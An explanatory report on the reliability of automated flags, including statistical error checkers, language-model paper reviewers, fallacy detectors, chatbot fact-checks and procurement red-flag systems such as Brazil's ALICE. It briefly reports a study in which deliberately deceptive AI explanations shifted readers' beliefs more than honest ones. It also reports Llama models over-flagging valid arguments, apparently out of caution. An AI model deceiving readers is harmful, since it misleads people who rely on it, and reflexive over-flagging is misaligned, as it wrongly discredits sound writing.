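The evidence triples the probability of manipulation, from 5% to about 16%, but a typing error is still by far the most likely cause. If the reviewer then confirms in the paper that statcheck read both results correctly, tool misreading is ruled out, and its 22% is divided between the other two causes in proportion to their probabilities. Typing error rises to about 80% and manipulation to about 20%.

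More errors in the same direction would strengthen the case for manipulation. If four such errors have a probability of 0.0625 under each innocent cause and 0.81 under manipulation, the probability of manipulation rises to 41% and that of typing error falls to 44%. This assumes that innocent errors are independent, but an author who always rounds down would make four favourable errors without intending to deceive.

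Authors may also check disappointing results more carefully than welcome ones, leaving more errors in their favour uncorrected. If each typing error had a 70% chance of favouring the hypothesis, the chance that two errors would both favour it would be 49%, and the probability of manipulation in the original example would be only 10%. *The Search for Significance* found patterns in psychology papers that suggest authors report results to their own advantage, but it acknowledges that they may do so unknowingly.

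Real data are only a rough guide to the starting probabilities. Lakens (2015), in *Checking your Stats, and Some Errors we Make*, examined 24,961 errors that statcheck had found in 258,105 tests. By far the most common was writing "<" instead of "=", as when an author reports a p-value of .0305 as "p < .03". Of 3,581 errors that changed whether a result was significant, Lakens attributed about 350 (about 10%) to the tool, whereas 40% of all flags were false in Schmidt's reanalysis. In another 369 cases, authors had reported p-values of .055 or more as .05 or less. Lakens considered this inexcusable, but the numbers alone don't show how many of those authors did it knowingly.

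### Why people infer intent too readily

The calculation also shows how an honest author can look guilty. If there was manipulation, the probability of the two favourable errors is 90%. People can easily mistake this for the probability of manipulation given the errors, which is 16%, and so overlook how rare manipulation was to begin with.

People also tend to explain behaviour by a person's character or wishes and overlook the situation. The psychologist Lee Ross named this tendency the fundamental attribution error in 1977. In a 1967 experiment, Edward Jones and Victor Harris had participants read essays for or against Fidel Castro. Even when participants knew that the writers had been told which side to take, they thought those who wrote in favour of Castro supported him more than those who wrote against him.

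A reviewer of a flagged paper sees a convenient number and an author's name, but not the tired co-author who copied the number from another screen, or the software that lost a symbol. Evelyn Rosset proposed in 2008 that people see actions as intentional by default and need mental effort to override this. In her experiments, participants who had to answer quickly were more likely to judge ambiguous actions, such as breaking a window, to be deliberate. If she is right, reviewers who hurry through flags are especially likely to see intent. Listing innocent causes first gives them other explanations to weigh against it.

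### What checks with language models have found

Language models can check proofs, tables and arguments that statcheck cannot read, and researchers now use them on a large scale. Google released its Deep Review tool in October 2026, after pilots on more than 15,000 manuscripts (Buntz, 2026, *Google opens Deep Review AI tool to help researchers catch manuscript errors*).

How often such flags are correct varies between studies. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to build a checker that looked for objective mistakes in machine-learning papers. The researchers reviewed 316 flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263 (83.2%), though most of the mistakes were minor. The checker also found 60% of the 90 errors they had planted in other papers. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, the mathematician Castillo-Ramirez (2026) reports that AI flagged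 mistakes in five of the few dozen papers he checked with it, and that all five flags were correct.

At the other extreme, *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites a 2025 test by Son and colleagues in which no model had a positive predictive value above 6.1%. That test covered errors serious enough for a published correction, whereas Bianchi and colleagues also counted wrong cross-references and typos in formulas. A checker can therefore be good at finding mistakes in general but bad at finding important ones. The score also depends on the reference standard, because a test that accepts only listed errors will count a flag on a real but unlisted error as false.

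*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* also cites a 2026 study by Chelate and Heuer, in which language models caught almost every planted flaw in statistical scripts but flagged 17% to 50% of the correct ones. If one script in ten were flawed and the models caught every flaw, 18% to 40% of their flags would be right.

Newer models find many more errors. *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Gomenyuk, 2026), a Russian news report, describes a test in which 15 models found between 53% and 99% of the methodological errors in clinical papers, while human reviewers found about 27%. These figures measure sensitivity, not how many flags were false. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) measured both in a test of 12 systems. Most systems had false positive rates below 10% on papers without planted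 errors, and flags on mathematics were the main source of false positives.

Checking the same paper with a different tool can help show whether a flag comes from the tool. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three models flagged most articles in eight journals as containing "clear errors", and one flagged almost every article. The number of flags depended much more on the model than on the journal. A manual check of 30 articles found only two with plausible problems, and those were too complex to settle. A flag gives almost no information about a particular article if the model flags nearly all of them.

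In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Most of the incorrect AI criticisms came from three weaknesses. The models did not know the conventions of a subfield, so they objected to legitimate exceptions. They also lost track of material in long papers and supplementary files, and they exaggerated minor issues. A reviewer can check for the first weakness by asking a specialist, and for the second by searching the supplementary files for whatever the model marked as missing.

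### A tool's explanation is not evidence of the cause

Many tools now explain their flags, and a specific, confident explanation can look like the result of an investigation. İlter's "confirmed hallucination" label gave this impression, but the broken identifiers it described came from faults in the pipeline itself. Statcheck's output presents the p-value as the error, but its manual, *What statcheck Can and Cannot Do*, explains that this is an assumption and that the test statistic or the degrees of freedom may be wrong instead.

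A language model bases its explanation on the same reading of the paper that led to the flag. If it missed a correction in the methods section, the explanation will repeat the mistake, so the explanation is not independent evidence for the flag. The model also has no access to what the author was thinking, or to the original output unless someone supplies it.

Automated systems can be much better at describing a discrepancy than at explaining it. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), AI agents tried to reproduce the results of social-science papers, and an automated system classified each difference by type and attributed it to a source. Human reviewers audited 53 of these differences and judged 96% of the type labels correct. They found the source attributions less reliable, especially when the system had chosen "other" or "unknown".

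An explanation is still useful if it shows the reviewer where to look. When Castillo-Ramirez asked ChatGPT to check a 2023 paper of his, it flagged the proof of Theorem 17 for misdescribing certain mathematical objects. He then had a specific claim to test, and he confirmed the mistake by working through the proof himself.

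## How do readers respond when a tool flags fallacies, bias or false claims?

Castillo-Ramirez could test the flag on Theorem 17 because he had written the proof. People who see a flag on a news comment or a headline usually did not write the text, may know little about the subject and often have no easy way to check it. A flag can therefore shift their beliefs even when it is wrong.

### How a fallacy detector classifies a passage

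A fallacy is a flaw in reasoning, such as attacking a speaker instead of the argument ("ad hominem") or concluding that one event caused another because it came first ("post hoc"). Researchers often build fallacy detectors by further training a language model on passages that people have labelled. One dataset, CoCoLoFa, contains 7,706 news comments and covers eight types of fallacy. Training adjusts the model to match the labels as closely as possible, but does not require it to check whether the reasons support the conclusion. If "therefore" appears more often in the fallacious comments than in the sound ones, the model can match more labels by treating the word as evidence of a fallacy.

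*Debiasing Logical Fallacy Detection for Real-World Robustness via Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Singh, 2026), a paper from a student workshop, tested a detector trained only on CoCoLoFa, a collection of comments. On other comments from the collection, the detector had an F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, of 86%. Singh then tested it on 300 arguments, mostly from Reddit, half of which were valid. About 60% of the valid arguments contained phrases such as "experts say" or "therefore", to see whether these would mislead the detector. It flagged 64% of the valid arguments, including one in which the speaker resolved to go to the gym more often because studies show that exercise is good for the heart. Its F1 score fell to 67.7%, about what a tool would get by flagging all 300 arguments.

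To correct this, Singh added 703 pairs of arguments that differed in logic but shared most of their wording. In one pair, a man has not eaten for 12 hours. The valid version concludes that he is probably hungry, and the fallacious one that he must be a terrible guitar player. Since both use "so" in the same place, the word no longer helps the model tell them apart. Singh also tested two of Meta's general-purpose Llama models, using either a carefully worded instruction or a simple question about whether the argument had a fallacy.

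| Detector | Fallacies caught | Valid arguments flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on CoCoLoFa only | 84% | 64% |
| Trained on CoCoLoFa and the pairs | 95.3% | 26.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, careful instruction | 98% | 9.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, simple question | 98.7% | 54% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, careful instruction | 98.7% | 18.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, simple question | 100% | 74% |

Singh suspects that the Llama models flag assertive reasoning out of caution. The wording of the question may also have contributed, because it mentions only a fallacy, whereas the careful instruction offers "valid" as an equal option. Both models date from 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current models, but the phrasing of a request to look for fallacies can change a chatbot's answer.

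The improved detector still flagged more than a quarter of the valid arguments. It labeled reasonable concerns about who had funded a study as personal attacks, and well-supported predictions of harm as "slippery slope" fallacies. If one argument in ten were fallacious and the error rates stayed the same, only about 28% of its flags would be correct. Ordinary text contains fewer misleading phrases than Singh's test, so the share of correct flags there could be higher.

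Some of these errors may be matters of opinion. Two people independently labelled 60 of the test arguments and agreed on 88.3% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.77. One argument the two labellers disagreed on was that Sally must be an atheist because she doesn't believe in God. One labeller thought this was a false choice because it left out agnostics, and the other thought it was true by definition.

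### What readers do with a fallacy flag

Even a correct fallacy label shows only that the stated reasons do not support the conclusion. If someone recovers after taking vitamins and concludes that the vitamins must have worked, the reasoning is bad, but the vitamins may have helped. Treating a conclusion as false because the argument for it is bad is called the "fallacy fallacy". The label is also not evidence that the writer meant to mislead, since people make bad arguments for things they sincerely believe.

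Lim, Kim and Perrault (2025) describe Iffy-Or-Not, a browser extension that highlights five types of fallacy in online discussions, suggests web searches and poses questions about each passage. It leaves the reader to decide whether the claim is true, and it includes a note about the fallacy fallacy, the mistake of assuming a claim is false because an argument for it is flawed. The researchers asked 18 people to read one Reddit post with the extension and another without it. For each post, participants had 15 minutes to choose two dubious passages and write a note about each for future readers.

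Participants started more searches with the extension than without it (an average of 4.1 against 2.9) and looked at more results (6.3 against 4.4). Thirteen said the extension made the task easier, though ratings of mental workload did not differ significantly. Participants were about equally satisfied with their notes either way. These results suggest that highlights can prompt people to investigate, but the study did not measure whether participants judged the claims more accurately.

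Few participants opened the explanations of the fallacies during the task. Most treated a highlight as a general sign that something was wrong with the passage, partly because they had already learned the fallacies in a walkthrough. Three admitted that they had committed the fallacy fallacy, which is dismissing a claim because an argument for it is flawed. The real number may be higher, because people can do this without noticing.

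The extension's users were told that its detector was 84% accurate. That figure came from a test in which most of the examples were fallacies from student quiz websites. The only examples without a fallacy were 99 statements of scientific fact, and judging by the published counts, the detector flagged about four of them. A plain fact is much easier to recognise as free of fallacies than a valid argument that contains "therefore", so the 84% figure doesn't measure how often the extension would wrongly highlight a sound argument on Reddit.

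An earlier experiment, *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2023), tested feedback phrased as questions instead of verdicts. In it, 204 people judged the logic of statements on divisive social issues. One statement, reproduced in Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning*, was that government action cannot bring about equality of opportunity, because Britain had repealed a 2010 equality bill. The question given as feedback was whether the failure of one bill meant that no other government action could succeed. Participants who received such questions recognised flawed statements better than those who got no feedback and those who got explanations from an always-correct system.

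A question leaves the reader to work out the answer, which may explain the advantage. But it also casts suspicion on a particular step in the argument, so a question about a sound step could mislead the reader too. Microsoft warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and recommends testing them with a system's actual users.

### When a chatbot checks the facts

The evidence on how readers respond is stronger for flags about whether a claim is true than for flags about whether an argument is sound. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 2,159 Americans and 40 political headlines, half true and half false. Some participants saw no fact-checks, some saw checks written by people, some were automatically shown checks by ChatGPT 3.5, and some could choose whether to open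 the ChatGPT checks. Separate groups said either whether they believed each headline or whether they would share it.

ChatGPT correctly called 18 of the 20 false headlines false. The often-quoted figure of 90% is this sensitivity, the share of false headlines it caught. It confirmed only three of the 20 true headlines, was unsure about 13 and called four false, a false positive rate of 20%. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), which reuses the data, counts "unsure" as wrong and puts the model's overall accuracy at 52%. With the same sensitivity and false positive rate, only a third of the model's "false" verdicts would be right if one headline in ten were false.

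The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. Readers who were automatically shown the AI checks scored 4.5 percentage points lower than those who saw none, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 points, mostly by increasing belief in true headlines. ChatGPT confirmed so few true headlines that its checks could do little to increase belief in them.

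ChatGPT's mistakes did affect readers. Belief in true headlines it called false fell by 12.75 points. Belief in false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9 points, though this result rests on only two headlines. Among people who could choose whether to see a check, those who opened one were more likely to believe false headlines, even ones ChatGPT had correctly identified as false. But they chose which checks to open, so the checks may not have caused the difference.

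Newer models make far fewer errors. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested chatbots based on GPT-5.1 that could search the web. Across two studies, 705 Americans rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each one with a chatbot and rated it again. One chatbot drew on left-leaning news sites and the other on right-leaning ones. The chatbots correctly labelled 80% to 91% of true headlines and 85% to 91% of false ones, depending on the chatbot and the study.

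The table gives the average change in trust. Participants used both chatbots in the first study and chose one in the second.

| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

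Correct verdicts raised readers' trust in true headlines and lowered it in false ones, which ChatGPT's checks in 2024 had mostly failed to do. But when a chatbot wrongly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell at least as much as when it correctly called a false one false. Readers showed little sign of recognising wrong verdicts, though they were somewhat better at resisting a chatbot that called a false headline true. They benefited overall because wrong verdicts were less common than correct ones.

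This study did not exactly repeat the 2024 experiment. Nobody rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so some of the change in ratings may come from thinking about them again. The accuracy figures may also overstate the chatbots' ability. The researchers took the false headlines from fact-checking websites such as Snopes and told the chatbots to cite such websites where possible. Someone had therefore already published the answer for many headlines, and a new rumour that nobody has investigated would be harder to judge.

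Explanations can make a wrong verdict more convincing. In an experiment with 589 people, *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (2025) found that AI explanations written to deceive increased belief in false headlines and reduced belief in true ones more than a wrong label alone did. They were also more persuasive than honest explanations. An ordinary fact-checking tool is not designed to deceive, so its mistakes may be less persuasive.

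A helpful conversation with an AI tool does not necessarily teach people to manage without it. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that such dialogues build no lasting skill in telling true claims from false ones. One user of Iffy-Or-Not expected to learn to spot fallacies unaided after seeing the same ones repeatedly, but Lim and colleagues did not test this.

### Claims without a flag

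A warning on one headline can also make headlines without warnings look more credible. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) explains this with Bayes' rule. A headline may have no warning because fact-checkers found it true or because nobody checked it. A reader who thinks fact-checkers may have found it true has a reason to trust it more.

Suppose a reader thinks half of all headlines are true, and that fact-checkers examine 30% of headlines and never make mistakes. The reader would expect all the true headlines and 70% of the false ones to appear without a warning. The chance that a headline without a warning is true would be 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7), or about 59%. If fact-checkers also marked the headlines they had confirmed, an unmarked headline would be unchecked, and its chance of being true would be 50%.

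In the first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw no warnings, while the other saw a "disputed" label on six of the false headlines. The second group rated the labelled headlines as somewhat less accurate than the first group did, and the unlabelled ones, both true and false, as slightly more accurate. The increase was almost a third the size of the reduction, according to the study notes in 1cademy's *The implied truth effect*.

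In a second experiment, 1,568 people answered questions about sharing headlines instead of about their accuracy, and the same two effects appeared. An additional group saw "TRUE" labels on some true headlines as well as "FALSE" labels on some false ones. In that group, the implied truth effect disappeared and even reversed slightly. Fewer people in the group assumed that someone had verified the unlabelled headlines, which supports the explanation based on Bayes' rule.

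The example above also shows when warnings do more harm than good. If fact-checkers examine 30% of headlines, readers reject the headlines that carry a warning and give the rest a 59% chance of being true, so their average belief in false headlines falls from 50% to 41%. But if fact-checkers examine only 5% and readers still assume 30%, average belief in false headlines rises to 56%. The harm in this example comes from readers overestimating the share of headlines that are checked, so a platform could reduce it by stating that share clearly.

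Fallacy highlights could have the same side effect. One participant in the small Iffy-Or-Not study worried that readers would think only the highlighted part was dubious and "everything else is accurate". This is a concern rather than a measured effect, but it resembles the omission errors of professional reviewers.

An explicit "unsure" verdict may not solve the problem, because readers can interpret it in different ways. In the experiment by DeVerna and colleagues, an uncertain response from ChatGPT increased belief in false headlines. In the two studies by He and colleagues, an "unverifiable" verdict reduced trust in false headlines, but it raised trust in true headlines in one study and lowered it in the other.

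### Biased language and readers' politics

Bias is harder to label than a false claim, because people may not agree on what neutral wording would look like. Researchers can instead label the source or the political effect of a story. In a study by He and colleagues, chatbots marked citations with blue or red badges, depending on whether the AllSides Media Bias Chart placed the news site on the left or right. To classify headlines, the researchers asked 356 people how good each one would be for Democrats or Republicans if it were true. They averaged the ratings and dropped 43 of the 200 headlines because their averages fell near the middle.

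Neither method identifies biased language. A red badge looks the same on a careful report and a slanted one from the same website. A headline about a senator's conviction is bad for the senator's party even if it is worded fairly.

Tools that analyze wording have to distinguish improper appeals to emotion from legitimate ones. Iffy-Or-Not's detector misclassified 24% of the emotional appeals in its test, compared with 9% of the personal attacks. Singh reports that human annotators also disagreed about the plea "Think of the poor families being torn apart!", which could be a legitimate moral argument or a fallacious appeal to pity. A reader's view of it may well depend on whether they support the policy. A tool trained on labels from people who share one political outlook may flag the other side's moral language more often.

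For fact-checks, at least, readers' politics seems to matter less than one might expect. A study by He and colleagues found that trust in a headline generally moved in the direction of the chatbot's verdict, whether or not the chatbot shared the reader's politics. The main exception was that confirming a true headline far from a reader's own views raised trust less when the reader also saw the chatbot as politically distant. False headlines showed no such pattern. Pennycook and colleagues likewise found that warnings worked particularly well on false headlines that suited the reader's politics, where one might expect the most resistance.

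Other studies have found political differences. He and colleagues cite two in which warning labels from Facebook and Twitter had less effect on Republicans. Politics also affected which tool people wanted. When participants could choose, 89% of liberals picked the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives picked the right-leaning one.

These results may not carry over to tools that highlight biased language. A reader can accept a correction about an event without accepting that a favourite columnist's wording is unfair. One participant in the Iffy-Or-Not study objected to flagging opinions at all, and asked why anyone needed a tool to comment on a statement like "I like orange shoes".

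### Forethought's plan to flag rhetoric everywhere

In *Design Sketches* (December 2025), Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, proposes running such a tool on everything people read. Its "rhetoric highlighting" would mark fallacies, loaded language, selective quotation, misleading statistics and citations that do not support the text. The tool would split a text into explicit and implied claims, retrieve the cited sources and other background, and run classifiers for different kinds of problem. It would then estimate how serious each problem is and decide which to show. Readers would see light underlining with a one-line explanation, and could open the evidence or hide whole categories. Writers could run the same checks before publishing.

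Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from changes in what people write. Politicians, companies and journalists would have less reason to distort if they knew readers would see their distortions marked. That could support what Forethought calls a high-honesty equilibrium, in which most public statements are reliable and people who mislead face consequences. For this to work, enough people must use the tool, and its flags must be accurate enough that honest writers don't suffer too, but not every reader has to become a better judge of evidence.

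At this scale, a tool needs to be very accurate. Forethought assumes that a person reads 600 sentences an hour (30 pages of 20 sentences each). If nearly all of them were sound, a false positive rate of 1% would produce about six wrong highlights an hour. Singh's improved detector, at the 26.7% rate from its difficult test, would produce about 160. With five model calls per sentence and 1,000 tokens (pieces of text) per call, an hour's reading would use 3 million tokens. Forethought puts the cost at a minimum of $1 and possibly tens or hundreds of dollars, too much for most people to leave the tool running. It suggests starting with important or widely read texts, where many readers could share the cost of one check.

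The plan to show only the most useful flags could strengthen the implied truth effect. A sentence may have no highlight because it is sound, because the tool missed a problem, or because the tool filtered out a flag as too minor or repetitive. Readers could not tell which unless the tool disclosed what it had left out.

The deeper problem is that a tool needs some standard for calling a statement misleading, and people disagree about what is true. Forethought discusses this problem for a related tool that would rate public figures on their past statements. Its best guess is to let users specify the sources they trust, or to mark a topic as controversial. Letting users choose sources may attract people who would reject a single authority. But if they chose sources as people chose chatbots in the study by He and colleagues, a liberal and a conservative could see different flags on the same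 article. Marking a topic as controversial avoids taking sides, but people who benefit from confusion could try to get a well-established fact marked this way by disputing it loudly.

Some types of flag are harder to judge than others. Deciding whether a phrase is too emotional requires a judgment about how much emotion the subject warrants. If an article may have misquoted a study, the tool can show the two passages side by side and let the reader compare them. One of the first products Forethought suggests is a citation checker that works this way.

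## What does a corruption red flag show?

Anti-corruption tools search contract records for red flags, which are indirect signs of corruption. They rely on indirect signs because an auditor who suspects corruption usually has no two texts to compare, as a reader does when checking a suspected misquotation.

### Five common indicators

Single bidding is only one of the usual indicators. Each of the five below can result from corruption or from ordinary circumstances.

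| Red flag | Corrupt explanation | Innocent explanation | Evidence that could separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single bid | Officials wrote the requirements for one firm or warned off its rivals. | Only one firm in the area can do the work. | Accounts from firms that considered bidding and did not |
| Short tender period | The buyer tipped off a favoured firm and left the others no time to prepare. | A flood made the purchase urgent. | The date when the buyer first knew of the need |
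| Repeated winner | Officials steer contracts to the firm, or its rivals agree to lose. | The firm is cheaper or already knows the equipment. | The losing bids, and any subcontracts that went to the losers |
| Link between bidder and official | An official favours a relative's company. | In a small town, many people are related or have worked together. | Whether the official declared the link and stepped aside |
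| Change after award | The firm bid low because officials had promised to raise the price later. | The builders struck rock that no survey had found. | Site records from before and after the award |

Several flags on one contract can share an innocent cause. For example, a remote town's only builder is the only bidder, wins every year and may well be a councillor's cousin, so all three flags reflect the town's isolation.

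A flag that appears on most contracts can't narrow the search much. The Open Contracting Partnership puts the share of single-bid tenders in the Dominican Republic at 60%. Even if every corrupt tender drew a single bid, the flag would raise the probability of corruption by a factor of only 1 ÷ 0.6, or about 1.7. For example, if 6% of all tenders were corrupt, at most 10% of the single-bid tenders would be.

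Less familiar indicators may work better. Decarolis and Giorgiantonio, in *Corruption red flags in public procurement*, tested indicators on Italian roadwork contracts from 2009 to 2015, including some taken from police and court practice. Decarolis (2020) lists the most effective as discretion in choosing the contractor, compliance with the minimum time for submitting bids, and subcontracting. These also have innocent explanations. For example, scoring bids on quality as well as price is a discretionary method, but honest buyers use it to avoid cheap, bad work.

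### Testing indicators when little corruption is proven

Researchers need to know which contracts were actually corrupt to measure how often a flag is right. Proven corruption is rare, and it comes only from cases that investigators happened to look for. Resimić (2025) calls this the selective labelling problem in *Harnessing artificial intelligence (AI) for anti-corruption*, a review for the U4 Anti-Corruption Resource Centre.

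Investigating only one kind of flagged contract can distort a test of red flags. Suppose 100 of 1,000 contracts are corrupt. In 50 of them, officials drove away rival bidders and left a single bid. The other 50 drew several bids, but officials inflated the price after the award. Investigators look only at single-bid contracts and prove corruption in ten. Measured against those ten, the single-bid flag has a sensitivity of 100% and a flag for later price changes has a sensitivity of 0%. If each flag catches every case of its own kind and none of the other, the true sensitivity of both is 50%.

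The same test understates the share of correct flags. Suppose 200 contracts drew a single bid and 50 of them (25%) are corrupt, but only ten cases have been proven. The test would count only those ten (5%) as correct flags.

Brazil's MARA project used past punishments to score the corruption risk of individual civil servants. According to Resimić, critics objected that it focused on staff of agencies with strong internal oversight and overlooked corruption that nobody had detected.

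Proven cases can still be informative. Resimić describes a 2023 study by Fazekas and colleagues of 78 known cartels (groups of firms that secretly coordinate their bids) from seven European countries. No single indicator reliably predicted cartel behaviour, but models that combined several were 77% to 91% accurate, depending on the country.

If few contracts are rigged, many of the flags would be wrong, as with AI-writing detectors. For example, if 5% of contracts were rigged, and a model classified 85% of rigged contracts and 85% of honest ones correctly, only about 23% of its flags would be right. The models may also do worse on cartels that differ from those the authorities have already caught.

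Because proven cases are scarce, some studies predict another red flag instead. Katona and Fazekas used about 119,000 Hungarian contracts to predict single bidding, and adding the wording of the tender documents raised their accuracy from 77% to 82%. Their model can help explain why tenders attract only one bid, but a correct prediction does not show whether the reason was corrupt.

*Validating corruption risk measures* (Gnaldi and Del Sarto, 2023) treats corruption as a latent trait, one that can't be observed directly. It applies item response theory, which is often used to analyze exams, to 15 red flags in Italian data. An exam question is useful if students who do well on the other questions tend to get it right. Similarly, a red flag is informative if it tends to appear with others that measure the same risk. The method doesn't require data on convictions, but it can't establish that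 the shared trait is corruption, since the flags on the remote town's contracts would also appear together.

Auditing a random sample of contracts would remove the influence of past suspicion on which contracts are checked, but auditors would spend many hours on contracts with no corruption. Brazil has inspected municipalities chosen by lottery. *Alice* (Rocha, Rezende and Oliveira, 2022) mentions these inspections mainly as compulsory work that left auditors less time for automated alerts.

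### How ALICE turns a tender notice into an audit

Those alerts came from ALICE, which Brazil's Office of the Comptroller General (CGU), the federal government's internal auditor, built in 2014. ALICE began with a list of 21 ways tender notices restrict competition. According to Rocha and colleagues, the developers programmed rules to detect 13 of them, assembled 140,888 past tenders for testing and set aside the rules that performed worst.

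ALICE collects notices and related documents every day from government purchasing websites and the official gazette. Borges, Belga and colleagues, in *ALICE*, describe three kinds of test:

- Text searches look for wording that may restrict competition, such as specifications so detailed that they favour one supplier.
- Data checks compare a purchase with government databases, for example to see whether a supplier is on a register of banned firms.
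- Price checks compare an item with past purchases, taking account of quantity and location.

The number of tests has stayed close to 40, with 40 in 2022 and 37 in 2025. One test looks for notices that demand a certificate with no basis in law, according to Dantas and Martins in *Estudo sobre a eficácia e a eficiência do uso da ferramenta Alice*.

ALICE emails its results to CGU auditors and to audit staff elsewhere in government, including the judiciary, states and municipalities. It had 891 users in 305 bodies at the end of 2024. It also automatically opens an audit task for the purchases that score highest on value and risk. A conventional audit takes about 400 days, but an auditor confirms or rejects one of these alerts within eight calendar days of the notice's publication, often before bidding takes place.

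Most alerts never reach that stage. In 2021, ALICE screened 139,566 purchases, of which 35,461 came from bodies that the CGU audits. Those 35,461 purchases produced 4,528 alerts, but the CGU's records contain analyses of only 646 (14%). Rocha and colleagues note that auditors may have settled others informally. According to Jornal Panorama Minas, the CGU started 206 preventive audits in 2024, about one for every 97 purchases within its remit.

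The CGU credits ALICE with the suspension or cancellation of tenders worth 9.7 billion reais (R$) between 2019 and mid-2022. That figure is the full value of the tenders, including those with errors but no fraud. The OECD's *Robot Alice* puts the financial benefit for 2019 to 2022 at R$1.3 billion.

### How often auditors confirmed the alerts

There is little published evidence on this. Dantas and Martins, both CGU auditors, examined 17 alerts from 2021 at three state-owned technology and telecoms companies. Their colleagues had upheld four (24%) and dismissed 13. One of the four upheld alerts was still under review, and one of the dismissed tenders appears twice in the list.

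Even a random sample of this size would be compatible with a true share of correct alerts anywhere from about 7% to 50%. The sample was not random because Dantas and Martins chose companies whose data were easy to obtain. State-owned companies also follow a different procurement law from ministries, and they recommend adapting ALICE's rules to that law, so the share of correct alerts could be higher at ministries.

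The upheld alerts mainly concerned excessive prices, unjustified estimates and requirements that limited competition. A careless but honest official could cause any of these problems. The buyers corrected three of the notices.

Those corrections saved R$18.4 million, which Dantas and Martins equate to about 60 years of an auditor's salary. One auditor usually handles an alert within seven working days, so at that rate all 17 would have taken at most 119 working days. One tender, for a modular data centre, accounted for 90% of the savings, but the other two saved about six years' salary. So a tool can be worth using even if three quarters of its alerts are wrong, provided that a false alert only takes up an auditor's time and doesn't damage a firm's reputation.

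### From low use in 2019 to the Alice 360 pilot

The CGU had let each audit department decide whether to use ALICE, and by 2018 the tool had fallen into disuse and almost disappeared. Rocha and colleagues report that the technology was adequate but no standard procedure required anyone to deal with the alerts.

The Federal Court of Accounts (TCU), Brazil's supreme audit institution, received a copy of ALICE in 2016 and had similar trouble. *Artificial ladies against corruption* (Neves, Silva and Carvalho, 2019) reports a survey about ALICE and three related systems, which 60 of 320 TCU auditors answered. They used Excel and Word most, and ALICE ranked fifth among their tools. One audit manager had to ask what ADELE, one of the other three systems, was. In interviews, developers mentioned an overload of emails and the worry that auditors might be penalised for not using an alert they had received.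 The TCU had deliberately offered no training, because its chief data officer thought the systems should be as easy to use as Netflix.

Only 19% of the auditors replied, so the survey may not represent the rest. Since 2019, the CGU has revived ALICE by linking it to the system in which auditors record their work, so that critical alerts become compulsory tasks. The CGU also switches off weak rules. Borges and colleagues write that fewer false positives have increased users' confidence.

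The TCU has developed Alice 360, which uses language models to look for overpricing. As Mendonça, Ramos and colleagues explain in *ALICE360*, the tool searches the national procurement portal for similar purchases, uses a language model to check that they are comparable and calculates a normal price range. It lists the purchases it used so that an auditor can inspect them. If it finds fewer than three, it returns "inconclusive".

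By November 2025, six state and municipal audit courts and two TCU departments were testing it. TCU's *ALICE 360 V2* (2025) reports that one team completed four investigations in the three hours that a single investigation used to take, and that inspectors in the state of Mato Grosso do Sul confirmed a case of overpricing. Each organisation sets its own minimum contract value, such as R$10,000 or R$1 million, to suit its budget and staff.

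The pilot's accuracy figures do not show how many alerts were right. Mendonça and colleagues report 94.1% precision in a limited sample, but that is the share of retrieved purchases that were truly similar. The TCU cites a "success rate" of 70–75% without defining success, and gives the same range for how well the software reads scanned documents. At that stage the tool compared only the portal's summary data, so an ambulance with intensive-care equipment could look overpriced beside a basic one if the summary left the equipment out.

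### Arguments over anti-corruption tools

One argument for these tools is that there are more contracts than auditors can check by hand. Brazilian agencies publish about 500 tender notices a day, and the CGU has roughly 1,157 people for all its audit work. Before ALICE, it reviewed notices in advance only after a complaint or when an auditor chose to. Fast screening also helps because a buyer can easily correct a notice before bidding, whereas recovering money after payment may require long legal proceedings. Ranking alerts by value and risk lets a small staff start with the largest contracts. However, people still have to review the alerts, and Resimić reports that staff shortages left some of ALICE's alerts unreviewed.

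Critics object to secret rules. Dantas and Martins did not list ALICE's rules because publication could help people evade them, but secrecy also keeps outsiders from finding faulty rules. Cardinal's rules are public, so a firm can contest a flag, but an offender can also learn how to avoid one. Resimić cites a compromise from Transparency International, under which independent experts periodically inspect the source code.

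Officials may adapt even to secret rules, for instance by buying information from an insider. If a friendly firm submits a second bid that it intends to lose, the single-bid flag disappears and the corruption continues. Some adaptation does good, though. An official who avoids a flag by allowing more time for bids gives honest rivals a better chance.

Developers can make evasion harder by combining indicators and retraining their models. Ukraine's DOZORRO, a civic monitoring system, avoided a fixed list of indicators. Twenty experts judged whether about 3,500 tenders looked risky, without seeing the amounts or the buyers' names, and the software was trained on their answers. This leaves offenders no list to work around, but it makes flags harder to explain. The flags also reflect what experts find suspicious, which may differ from what is corrupt.

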